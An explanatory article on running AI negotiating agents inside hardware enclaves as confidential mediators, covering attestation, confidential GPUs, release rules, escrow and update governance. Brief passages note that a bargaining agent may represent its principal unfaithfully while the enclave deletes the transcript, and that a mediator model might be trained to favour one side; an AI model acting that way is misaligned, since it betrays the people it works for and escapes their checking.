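# Trusted execution environments as confidential mediators between AI agents

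## What problem is a confidential mediator meant to solve?

A confidential mediator is a neutral party that takes private information from two or more sides of a negotiation and returns only a result, such as a price, a recommendation or an agreement. Lawyers, brokers and auditors have long done versions of this job. Recent proposals give it to a language model, or a pair of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation, their principal), running inside a trusted execution environment. This environment, which engineers often call an enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what happens in it.

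### The disclosure problem

Suppose a small company has found a recipe for a better battery, and its AI agent offers the recipe to a large manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer's agent will not pay before seeing the recipe, because it may be useless in the manufacturer's factories. The seller's agent will not show the recipe before payment, because the manufacturer could then make the battery without paying. The companies may fail to reach a deal even though both would gain from one at some price.

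Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic account of the buyer's difficulty, known as Arrow's information paradox. The buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost." A buyer who cannot inspect the information may base his offer on what similar information has been worth in the past, so an excellent battery recipe attracts an offer fit for an average one. Selling the recipe openly does not help the seller much, since any one buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and end the monopoly. A seller without a factory also gains little by keeping the recipe to himself.

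The seller's fear is known more generally as hold-up, in which one side discloses or invests first and the other exploits the fact that this can't be undone. In the model in *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the buyer can take whatever the seller has revealed, so the seller reveals nothing and earns only what the invention brings in without the buyer. The paper's example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison showed his invention and then spent some forty years in dispute with officials who kept changing the conditions of the reward. The paper also cites a study by Dushnitsky and Shaver of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many investment relationships never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation.

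The secret can also be ordinary business information. A company's purchasing agent must know the company's stock levels, deadlines and price limits to bargain, and a supplier's agent would benefit from knowing them too. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that restricting the purchasing agent's access to this data doesn't solve the problem, because the agent needs it to reason, and that even a hint of low stock in a message can shift bargaining power. In the battery case, both the seller and the manufacturer have secrets of this kind. The seller's include the lowest price it would accept and how soon it will run out of money.

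Some secrets don't warrant this much protection. Arrow also observed that weak protection of existing knowledge benefits society, since the efficient price of something that costs nothing to copy is zero. But the paradox weakens the incentive to invent and prevents trades.

### Why patents and non-disclosure agreements help only in part

A patent would let the seller publish the recipe and still charge for its use. But as Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*, publication also shows competitors what to design around. Arrow called legal property rights in information "only a partial barrier" and doubted that patent law could ever cover every use of an idea. For example, if a metal turns out to resist high heat, an inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery. Arrow thought patent law would have to be unimaginably complex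 to charge for that use. A rival battery maker who learns which additive worked is in the same position as that inventor. Employees who change firms also take knowledge with them.

A non-disclosure agreement keeps the recipe out of public view, but the seller can enforce it only after misuse has occurred, and must then notice the misuse, collect evidence, sue and demonstrate harm. Stephenson and colleagues stress the first of these steps, because in principle the seller must monitor every use that anyone might make of what it disclosed. The manufacturer also takes a risk by signing, since it accepts possible liability in exchange for information that may be worth little. That risk is greater if its own laboratory is already working on a similar chemistry. Stricter enforcement would reassure the seller but increase the manufacturer's risk, since courts would then penalise more firms that had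 copied nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues propose protecting the recipe during the negotiation instead, with what they call an "ironclad NDA". Agents for both sides would examine the recipe inside an enclave, which would release the recipe and payment together if the agents agreed and delete everything if they did not. The protection depends on the enclave being secure and the agents being competent to judge the invention.

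### What a mediator is, and why two agents lack one

In game theory, a mediator is a party outside the game that receives a private report from each player, applies a rule the players know in advance, and sends messages back. The players may still lie in their reports or ignore the messages, so the theorist looks for a rule under which it is in each player's interest to report truthfully and follow the messages. In the battery example, the seller would report the recipe and its lowest price, and the manufacturer would report its production methods and its highest price. The mediator would work out whether the recipe suits the factories and reply with either a price or "no deal", and after "no deal" the manufacturer would still not have the recipe.

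Cryptographers state the same task more formally. Parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want the value y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) of a function they have agreed on. They should get the correct answer without learning one another's data in the process. The problem is trivial if there is someone they all trust, because they can send their data to that person, who computes F and announces y.

Real mediators have interests of their own, although theory usually assumes a trustworthy one. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees all the bids can invent one just below the highest and keep the extra money the winner pays. Schlegel and Sun cite work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard mechanisms are infeasible when auctioneers are free to exploit what they learn, unless some further device binds them.

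Two AI agents with different owners have difficulty finding a mediator that both sides can trust. If the session runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer can read the memory and copy the recipe. If it runs on the seller's servers, the seller can read the manufacturer's price limit in the same way. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a filter that checks each message before it leaves a company, but each company governs only its own filter, so this does not provide a mediator that both sides can trust. A third company could host the session, but its administrators, or those of its cloud provider, could read everything, and the parties would be relying on another contract. A human expert could inspect the recipe and give an opinion, but could not verifiably forget it afterward.

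Ordinary software has a similar weakness, since its operator may keep a hidden copy. Its advantage over the human expert is that suitable hardware can limit what the operator sees. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, argue that a capable model in a constrained environment can act as the missing third party, especially for questions too loosely defined for existing cryptographic methods. Whether a recipe suits a particular factory is one such question. They acknowledge that there is no standard yet for who should run the model, and suggest a neutral host with enclave hardware, so that the parties need to trust the host less.

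### How an enclave works

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, and on a cloud server, the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read every customer's. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes the enclave as an attempt at secure remote computation, which means running software with some guarantee of secrecy and correctness on a computer owned by an untrusted party.

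The first part is isolation. The processor stops other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading or altering the enclave's contents. Data are in clear text inside the processor package, but the processor encrypts them before sending them to the memory chips outside. The encryption key never leaves the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

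Isolation alone would not reassure the seller, who is far away and cannot tell whether the machine contains an enclave at all, or what program is in it. Measurement and attestation deal with this. While the program loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one character of the program changes. This hash is the measurement. Attestation is the procedure by which a remote party checks it. In the version that Costan and Devadas set out, adapted to the battery sale, it runs as follows:

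1. The seller's agent picks a secret number A and sends the enclave the value gᴬ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to work back from gᴬ to A.
2. The enclave picks its own secret number B. It replies with gᴮ and a signature, made with the hardware's attestation key, over gᴬ, gᴮ and the measurement.
3. The agent checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware. Because the signature covers the fresh value gᴬ, an old recording will not pass.
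4. The agent compares the measurement with the hash of the program that both companies agreed to use. If the two differ, it stops.
5. Both ends compute the same key, gᴬᴮ, which an eavesdropper who saw only gᴬ and gᴮ cannot do. The agent encrypts the recipe with this key and sends it.

The manufacturer's agent goes through the same steps separately. The machine's owner can still load a different program, but it will have a different hash, so neither agent will send it anything.

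All of this depends on the third step, which relies on a chain of keys that ends with the chip's manufacturer. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential computing in public clouds, describes Intel's chain. Intel's certificate authority certifies a provisioning key. A small Intel enclave uses that key to sign the public half of an attestation key, and another enclave signs the report with the attestation key. The verifier follows the signatures back to Intel. AMD derives its signing key from fuses that it sets in the chip during manufacture, and NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each graphics processor.

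### The hardware, and where a large model fits

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program, or a selected part of one, inside an enclave. In Costan and Devadas's example, a service that analyses medical images would put the decryption and analysis code in the enclave and leave the code that receives and stores uploads outside. This keeps the trusted code small. SGX does not extend to graphics processors (GPUs), which normally run large language models. It suits the small parts of a mediator, such as the release rule that decides what leaves the enclave, to whom and on what condition.

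Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which arrived with the fourth generation of its Xeon server chips, enclose an entire virtual machine with its own operating system. The result is usually called a confidential virtual machine. Existing software can run inside it largely unchanged, which *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes as the attraction of this design for whole agent services. The drawback is that far more code sits inside the boundary, where a bug can do harm.

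AMD's counterpart is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). A small, separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and signs the attestation reports. SEV-SNP also guards against an operator who cannot read the memory but tampers with it, for instance by replacing an encrypted page with an older copy. A table records which virtual machine owns each page and the address where it belongs, and the hardware raises a fault when an access does not match (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

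NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with its Hopper generation of GPUs, extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that this mode needs a TDX or AMD confidential virtual machine, which sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the links between Hopper H100 GPUs were unencrypted, so when a model was spread over several GPUs, the traffic between them had to go through the host machine. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links.

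Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the Blackwell B100 does, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations control access to GPU memory but leave its contents in plain text, because encrypting every access would be too slow. A cautious principal would assume the contents are in plain text. Reading the memory directly would require opening the chip package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

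A large model therefore belongs in a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine joined to NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and current hardware can run it this way with little loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models, including one with 397 billion parameters, with the protection on and off on one machine with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. According to NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin Platform*, the company's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs.

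### Who must still be trusted

The parties still have to trust the chip maker. For an AMD machine, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead write that this means trusting that the silicon has no back doors, the firmware has no exploitable holes, the root keys are kept safe and the certificates are authentic. Intel publishes the source code of its TDX module, but *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) points out that customers must trust Intel that the signed version matches the code they reviewed. If the mediator also uses an NVIDIA GPU, the parties must trust NVIDIA too, and most of its design is closed. All this requires less trust than relying on a whole cloud company and its staff, but the remaining trust is concentrated in the chip makers, and a failure at one of them would affect every mediator on its hardware.

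Whoever has physical access to the running machine is another such party. In a cloud data centre, this is usually the company that also runs the hypervisor, so the seller relies on that company to guard the hardware despite not trusting it to run the software. This matters because researchers have broken current enclaves by attaching equipment to the memory. The company can also switch the machine off at any time, which reveals nothing but can stall a negotiation.

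The third group is the people who wrote the code inside the enclave, and attestation verifies much less about their work than people tend to assume. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead write that the measurement, a hash of the program, is "identity, not behavior". A mediator program can produce a valid report even if it has a back door, instructions that quietly favour the manufacturer, or a bug that prints the recipe in an error message. The hash is useful only to someone who has examined the program or trusts someone else to have done so. On some machines, it also leaves out relevant software. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers cannot yet attest the software that manages the links between GPUs on NVIDIA's B300 systems.

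A language model makes that examination harder. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice requires open models and open infrastructure, because the parties need the weights and the code to know what the hash stands for. Even with the weights, nobody can tell from billions of numbers how the model will judge a battery recipe or what it will reveal. Both companies can confirm that they are dealing with the model they chose, but they have to test it to find out whether they chose well.

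## How would a mediation session inside an enclave run?

Most of the work in a session happens before anyone sends a secret. In the battery sale, the seller and the manufacturer agree on a program, build it, and check that the enclave is running it. They send the recipe and the price limits only after that.

### Agreeing on the program and building it

Shumailov and colleagues say the parties must agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. They illustrate this with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two could agree on Google's open model Gemma, a prompt to identify the larger of two numbers, inputs restricted to 32-bit integers, and "first" or "second" as the only permitted outputs. In the battery sale, the inputs would be the recipe, the manufacturer's production data and two price limits, and the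 output would be a price or "no deal". If the companies did not restrict the output, the manufacturer could ask which additive the recipe uses and might get an answer.

Each company then needs to check that the source code it has read matches the measurement it will see in the attestation report. The measurement covers the compiled program, and two compilations of the same source often differ, for example because the compiler writes the time into the file. The manufacturer could therefore approve every line of the source and still not know whether the enclave was running it. A reproducible build solves this by producing identical bytes every time. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes making one by fixing every library and tool to an exact version by its hash and using a toolchain designed to give the same result each time. Both companies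 can then compile the program on their own computers and compare measurements.

Few enclaves in use meet this standard. *They don't care about this* (Yarom, 2026) examined 115 deployments on Intel and AMD hardware and found that 91% were not reproducible. In 80% of cases, the operator did not supply both the source code and a reference build. Timestamps are easy to remove, but reproducibility is harder to achieve when several organisations contribute parts and none controls the whole build. Two companies commissioning a mediator could at least make reproducibility a condition of taking part.

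Another option is to run the compiler in an enclave, so that the hardware signs a statement linking the source to the finished program. *Kettle* (2026) explains that such an attestable build saves the verifier from rebuilding the program but requires more trust in the hardware. The method also works for secret code. In the version in *Attestable Audit* (2026), the verifier receives only the source's hash and the measurement of the resulting program. The seller could use this to hide its agent's negotiating strategy. The manufacturer would know that the agent came from a particular source file, but not what the file contained.

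### Launch, attestation and the encrypted channel

The host now starts the confidential virtual machine and loads the model. The program's measurement may not cover the model's weights, so they need a separate hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype on an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its program hashes the weights once at startup, which took about a minute for models of seven to nine billion parameters, and the enclave signs the result. Without this step, the host could run the approved program with a different model, such as one trained to undervalue recipes.

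Each company's agent then asks for two attestation reports, one on the virtual machine and one on the GPU. It sends a fresh random number, or nonce, with each request so that the host cannot reuse an old report from a machine that has since changed. Without the GPU report, the recipe could go from a genuine virtual machine to a GPU with its protection switched off. Ordinary software should check the reports, because a language model's only evidence about its surroundings is the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park also found in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) that models react inconsistently to a valid report.

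The signed key exchange described earlier also ties the encrypted channel to the attested enclave. Without that link, the host could pass on the genuine report, substitute its own encryption key and read everything the agent sends. *RealmEye* (2026) describes RA-TLS, a method that builds the link into TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force is drafting a standard for attested TLS. A weak link between key and report can allow relay attacks, in which the agent accepts a genuine report as evidence about the wrong machine.

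The designs also differ in how long the link lasts. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes long-lived keys, keys that the operator renews periodically, and links that hold for one session. With a long-lived key, the seller learns that the enclave was sound when it obtained the key, which may have been months ago, so a single-session link is safer for a one-off sale.

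The agents can now send their secret inputs. The seller's agent sends the recipe and the lowest price it will accept, and the manufacturer's agent sends its production data and a budget. In Duddu and He's prototype, the enclave also signs a hash of each input, which records what each party submitted without revealing it. Without this signed hash, the seller could have one recipe evaluated and later claim to have submitted another.

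### Two loyal agents or one neutral model

In the "ironclad NDA" of Stephenson and colleagues, usually called NDAI after their paper, each company's own agent bargains inside the enclave. Once the manufacturer's agent has seen the recipe, it either makes an offer within its budget or exits. The seller's agent checks the offer against its own threshold and then accepts or exits. The budget limits the damage if the manufacturer's agent overestimates the recipe, and the threshold protects the seller from an offer that is too low. If either agent exits, or an agreed time runs out, the session ends without a deal. Bottazzi and Park give the program in a few lines, which in simplified form are:

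```
function session(seller_agent, buyer_agent):
    result = negotiate(seller_agent, buyer_agent)
    if result is a deal:
        return result
    otherwise:
        return nothing
```

Each company can choose its own model and write its own prompt, which it can send privately over the encrypted channel. The companies need to agree only on the code surrounding the agents. That code has to be strict, because the manufacturer's agent has read the recipe and the manufacturer would like to have it without paying. If the agent could attach a free-text comment when it exits, it could use the comment to send the manufacturer the recipe. The copy of the agent that enters the enclave must also never leave it.

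An agent that takes instructions from one side may still serve that side badly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, shows that reaching an agreement does not prove that the agent represented its principal faithfully. An enclave makes poor representation harder to detect because it deletes the transcript that the principal could have checked.

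In the other architecture, one neutral model reads both sides' information and proposes an outcome. Duddu and He's prototype works this way. Both companies must approve the model and the prompt, and neither can give the model private instructions about whose side to take. But this gives the companies a reason to bargain over the prompt. If the prompt asks for "a fair price", how the companies split the gain depends on how the model interprets "fair", and the seller might prefer a prompt that mentions its years of research.

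Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a neutral model with people, without an enclave. They had 344 participants negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, pairs that reached a deal then had separate, confidential interviews with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A second agent read both interviews and drafted a new agreement, which took effect only if both people accepted it, as they did 87% of the time. The drafts mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would price a battery recipe. GPT-4.1's weights are also secret, so two companies could not inspect the model they were agreeing to use.

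Yang and Nyarko say their model owes duties to both parties. They discuss an objection from the legal scholars Khan and Pozen that a company running such a service cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Another scholar, Tuch, replies that the law already governs many people who owe duties to several principals. An enclave weakens the objection as it applies to the company hosting the model, because that company should be unable to see the data or change the program. It does not protect against a developer who trained the model to favour large manufacturers.

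The two architectures can be combined. Shumailov and colleagues imagine research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same problem. Models with access to each group's private notes communicate inside one enclave, while a separate enclave restricts the output to yes or no.

The table shows what the companies learn if everything works as intended. Its first two rows apply Bottazzi and Park's comparison to the battery sale.

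| Setting | Seller after a deal | Manufacturer after a deal | Both after no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on ordinary servers, with logs | The terms and every message, including bids | The recipe, the terms and every message | Every message, including the recipe and bids |
| NDAI | The agreed terms | The agreed terms and the recipe | That there was no deal |
| One neutral model | The accepted proposal | The accepted proposal and the recipe | That there was no deal, and any proposal they rejected |

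A neutral model can reveal more after a failed session because people must see a proposal before deciding on it. If the model proposes €4 million and the manufacturer declines, the manufacturer may infer that the seller's lowest price is €4 million or less. The companies could avoid this by giving the model their price limits in advance and having it return a price only if that price is within both limits.

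### Release and deletion

The release rule can be as simple as a short list of permitted outputs. If the companies want an explanation as well as a price, the program has to examine free text. In Duddu and He's prototype, a monitoring model reads each answer and a rewriting model removes any protected information that the monitor finds. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds and rewriting it another 29.4, while producing the original took two or three. The time taken to generate an answer could also reveal its length, so the program makes the model generate the same number of tokens, or pieces of text, every time and then removes the padding.

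The enclave then signs a hash of the prompt, inputs, model and output. Either company can use the signature to prove that the agreed model produced this result from the submitted inputs. Without the signature, the host could replace "no deal" with a price, and the companies would have no evidence of the change.

After a failed negotiation, the NDAI program returns nothing, but this alone doesn't erase the recipe. Copies remain in the processor's memory, on the GPU, and in the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read. Forough and colleagues note that such caches contain enough to reconstruct a conversation word for word. They cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one user of a shared GPU read such data from another user's earlier session.

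The mediator must be stateless, meaning it retains nothing between sessions. Generating text does not alter a model's weights, so in practice the program must clear all working memory and must not train on the session or save notes from it. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2025 that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs had no built-in way to guarantee this, and that operators had to isolate the GPU and turn it off and on again. The program must also erase the session's encryption keys, since the host may have stored the encrypted messages.

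Logs can also preserve data that the session was supposed to delete. Engineers often set up model servers to record prompts and errors, and any record written to an ordinary disk would outlast the session. The agreed program has to turn this logging off, which is one reason for both companies to read its settings as well as its main code.

Using outside tools creates copies of information that the enclave can't control. If the mediator searched the web for an additive's price, the search company would learn the additive's name and could keep it. The negotiating companies can load reference material into the enclave beforehand, but a mediator without outside tools may judge the recipe less well. Forough and colleagues add that even when the content stays encrypted, the host may see which tools an agent uses and how many rounds a negotiation takes.

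They also warn that a host may be able to return an enclave to an earlier saved state. The manufacturer could then rerun the session with different offers until it found the seller's lowest price. If every attempt required a new nonce and new keys, the manufacturer could not do this unless the seller's agent agreed to take part each time.

### Exchanging the recipe and the money

If the recipe leaves the enclave before the money arrives, the manufacturer can refuse to pay, and the seller faces the same hold-up as before. The companies can avoid this with escrow. The manufacturer deposits money with a bank before the session, and the bank pays the seller when it receives a signed result from the enclave. If there is no deal, the bank returns the deposit.

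A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money by fixed rules, can take the bank's place. Stephenson and colleagues propose this for NDAI. Liu and Green (2025), in *zk-agreements*, work out the payment side for ordinary commercial contracts, with a rental deposit as their example:

1. The parties sign the contract and record a cryptographic commitment to it on the blockchain, together with its total value, v. The commitment fixes the terms without showing them.
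2. An enclave evaluates whether the parties have met the terms and produces a ratio, r, between 0 and 1.
3. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, links the ratio to the recorded contract.
4. The smart contract checks the proof, pays v × r to the seller and returns v × (1 − r) to the buyer.

In the battery sale, v would be the manufacturer's deposit and r would be the agreed price divided by that deposit. With a deposit of €10 million and an agreed price of €6 million, r would be 0.6. Liu and Green's method hides the contract's terms, but the smart contract needs both v and r, so anyone reading the blockchain could work out the price. The seller could also see the deposit before bargaining began. The manufacturer should therefore deposit more than it is willing to pay and send its real limit only to the enclave.

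The exchange is still not perfectly simultaneous, because the enclave can reach the blockchain only through its host. The host could let the payment go through and then switch off the machine before the enclave sends the recipe. To reduce this risk, the enclave could send the manufacturer an encrypted copy of the recipe once the agents agree, leaving only a short key to release after payment. Several enclaves run by different providers could each hold a share of the key. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting secrets this way to make theft harder, so that any k of the n enclaves can reconstruct the whole. If k is smaller than n, the manufacturer could also get the key when one provider's machine is down.

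### What confidential mode costs

Confidential GPU mode adds little overhead to a session like this, although measurements vary with the hardware, workload and software. The table shows Asad and Grunseid's results by workload. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested smaller models on a single older GPU in Google's cloud.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput | Source |
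|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1 request at a time, 2,048 output tokens | None measurable | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 with TDX | Same model and output length, 64 requests at once | 5.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 with TDX | Same model, 32 requests at once, 256 output tokens | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 with TDX | Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, about 32,000 input and 256 output tokens | 1.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
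| 1 × H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 × H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed, while the table divides by the unprotected speed, as Asad and Grunseid do. Average response times on the H100 rose by 21% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. An earlier test in *Confidential LLM Inference* found a throughput loss of only 4 to 8% on H100s. Poorly configured software may explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause.

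A battery negotiation would resemble the single-request case, with long input documents and a few thousand tokens of bargaining. Attestation adds little to the running time. In Duddu and He's question-answering test, producing the signed reports and hashes increased it by about 0.1%.

Preparation takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those rates, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200 would take about 52 seconds instead of 4. The operator must also hash the weights and may have to restart the GPU afterwards. A service handling many short disputes would want to spread these delays over several sessions by reusing a running machine, but that makes it harder to guarantee that nothing remains from the previous session.

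## Which guarantees does a mediator need, and what can supply them?

A session like this combines several protections. The enclave hides the recipe from the host, the release rule limits what comes out, and signed hashes show which program ran. Before taking part, a company needs to know which protections come with the hardware and which it has to arrange itself.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) says a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces an agreement about who should learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Examples are a secret ballot and a sniffer dog, which shows that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

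Trask and colleagues name three obstacles. One is the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can use it and pass it on with no technical limit. This is why the seller fears hold-up. They think no tool can truly solve the copy problem, and an enclave only postpones it, because once the manufacturer has bought the recipe, its engineers can copy it like any other document.

The bundling problem is that proving one fact often means revealing others. A driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals everything else on the card, and a birth date cut out of it would convince nobody. To prove that its battery survives 3,000 charging cycles, the seller might have to share laboratory notebooks that also contain its suppliers' names and the results of failed experiments.

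An independent laboratory could read the notebooks and report only the cycle life. But the laboratory would then hold the secrets, and someone would have to watch it, which is the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) also describes an edit problem, in which a recipient can't tell whether the sender altered a document before passing it on. For example, the seller could delete a fire from its test report without the buyer knowing.

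### The five guarantees in the battery sale

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five guarantees and compare them to the protections on a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving sensitive details out of the text provides output privacy. The signature provides input verification, the wax seal provides output verification, and a locked safe that only the recipient can open provides flow governance.

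Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it. Without it, an administrator at the hosting company could copy the recipe from the server's memory and offer it to a rival battery maker. Enclaves exist mainly to prevent such copying.

Output privacy means that the recipient of a result can't work out the inputs from it. Suppose the agreed program sets the price halfway between the two companies' limits. The manufacturer submits a limit of €8 million and receives a price of €6 million. It can now calculate that the seller would have accepted €4 million, because 2 × 6 − 8 = 4, and use this in the next negotiation. The seller's limit has leaked even though the enclave worked perfectly. The release rule has to prevent this, for example by adding noise to the price. A model that writes free text can also reveal secrets in its answers, which is why Duddu and He consider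 an enclave insufficient on its own.

Input verification lets a party check where an input came from or whether it has a stated property. Without it, the seller could submit test results for a battery it never built, and the mediator would set a price based on them. A signed hash of the file proves only that the seller submitted that file.

Output verification lets the parties check how a result was produced. Without it, the host could run a cheaper model than the agreed one unnoticed. Attestation and signed hashes let the parties detect such a swap, but they don't show that the model judged the recipe well. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a course summary from a non-profit that promotes privacy technology, includes accuracy and fairness under output verification and suggests testing a secret algorithm through a second private session. The manufacturer could, for instance,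 first test the mediator on twenty recipes whose worth it already knows.

Flow governance determines who may change the other four guarantees. Without it, after both companies had approved the program, the hosting company could install an update that keeps a transcript.

Some information flows need fewer guarantees. Trask and colleagues think a scheme for analysing household electricity use could do without verification, because nobody involved gains by falsifying the data. In the battery sale, both companies could gain by lying, so they need all five guarantees.

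| Guarantee | What the enclave supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Isolation and encryption of the recipe and price limits during the session | Physical security, and code that keeps no logs |
| Output privacy | Assurance that the agreed release rule is the one running | A release rule and a model that don't give the inputs away |
| Input verification | A signed record of what each company submitted | Evidence that the submission is true, such as signed laboratory records |
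| Output verification | Evidence that the agreed program and model produced the result | Tests of whether the model's judgement is any good |
| Flow governance | A new measurement whenever the measured program changes | Agreement on who approves changes and who holds the keys |

### Who may change the mediator

An agent that accepts only one measurement will refuse to connect to an altered program. But whoever controls the agent's list of acceptable measurements decides which programs can act as the mediator. If the hosting company signs the list, it can approve an update that lets it read transcripts, and every attestation report will still be valid.

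OpenMined distinguishes three ways of arranging such control. Under unilateral governance, one key holder decides. Under consensus governance, all the holders must agree, so each has a veto. Under a threshold scheme, any k of the n holders can act together. Raising k means that more dishonest holders are needed to force through a harmful change, but fewer holders (n − k + 1) are needed to block a necessary one.

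| Who approves an update | Holders needed to force a harmful update | Holders needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | 1 | 1 |
| The seller and the manufacturer, both | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of the seller, the manufacturer and an auditor | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

For a single sale, the natural choice is to require both companies to approve each version. The seller will not knowingly approve one that shows its recipe to the manufacturer, and if one company blocks a repair, the other can walk away. If an auditor also had a vote and two approvals out of three were enough, the manufacturer and the auditor could approve a version that leaks the recipe against the seller's wishes. A standing service with hundreds of customers can't give each of them a veto, so it would need a threshold scheme. Trask and colleagues suggest giving shares of control to outside bodies that are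 unlikely to collude, such as funders or consumer groups.

A harmful update does the most damage when the mediator already holds secrets. If a negotiation lasts several weeks, the enclave may have to store an encrypted copy of the recipe in case it restarts. If any version of the program signed by the approvers can get the storage key, an update could decrypt a recipe that the seller submitted under the old version. The seller can prevent this by keeping the key and sending it to the enclave after each restart, once the seller's agent has checked the measurement.

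Approvers also have to know what they are approving, so every update needs a reproducible or attestable build. The measurement must also cover everything the mediator's guarantees depend on. If the program reads its prompt from an ordinary file, the host can rewrite the prompt without changing the hash. The companies should put the prompt, the list of permitted outputs and the hash of the model's weights inside the measured program.

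No arrangement between the two companies binds the chip maker, which writes the firmware and decides which hardware counts as genuine. The companies can refuse a firmware version with a known flaw, but they can't fix it themselves. Third parties may also have a claim to be consulted, such as a university that owns part of the recipe and so has an interest in where it goes.

### Running the same mediator with cryptography

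Cryptographers have long tried to replace the trusted third party with mathematics, which would remove the need to trust the chip maker. A fair test of this approach uses the same task, in which a language model reads the recipe and the manufacturer's production data, judges whether they are compatible, and proposes a price.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function of their secrets without showing them to one another. The simplest version is additive secret sharing, which OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* explains with small numbers. Applied to the halfway price, with two computers run by organisations that don't collude, it works like this:

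1. The seller splits its limit of 4 into −11 and 15. The manufacturer splits its limit of 8 into 23 and −15.
2. The first computer receives −11 and 23 and adds them to get 12. The second receives 15 and −15 and gets 0.
3. The computers publish their totals. The sum is 12, and half of that is the price, 6.

Neither computer has had access to a limit. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a single share contains no information about the limit. Additions are fast because each computer does them alone. A language model also needs functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The computers have to exchange messages many times to compute these functions.

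Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. The manufacturer could encrypt its production data and send it to the seller, whose computer would run the model on that data and the recipe. Only the manufacturer could decrypt the answer. If the companies wanted a third party to do the computing, someone would have to hold the decryption key. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that many blockchain systems split this key among members of a committee, which means trusting them not to collude.

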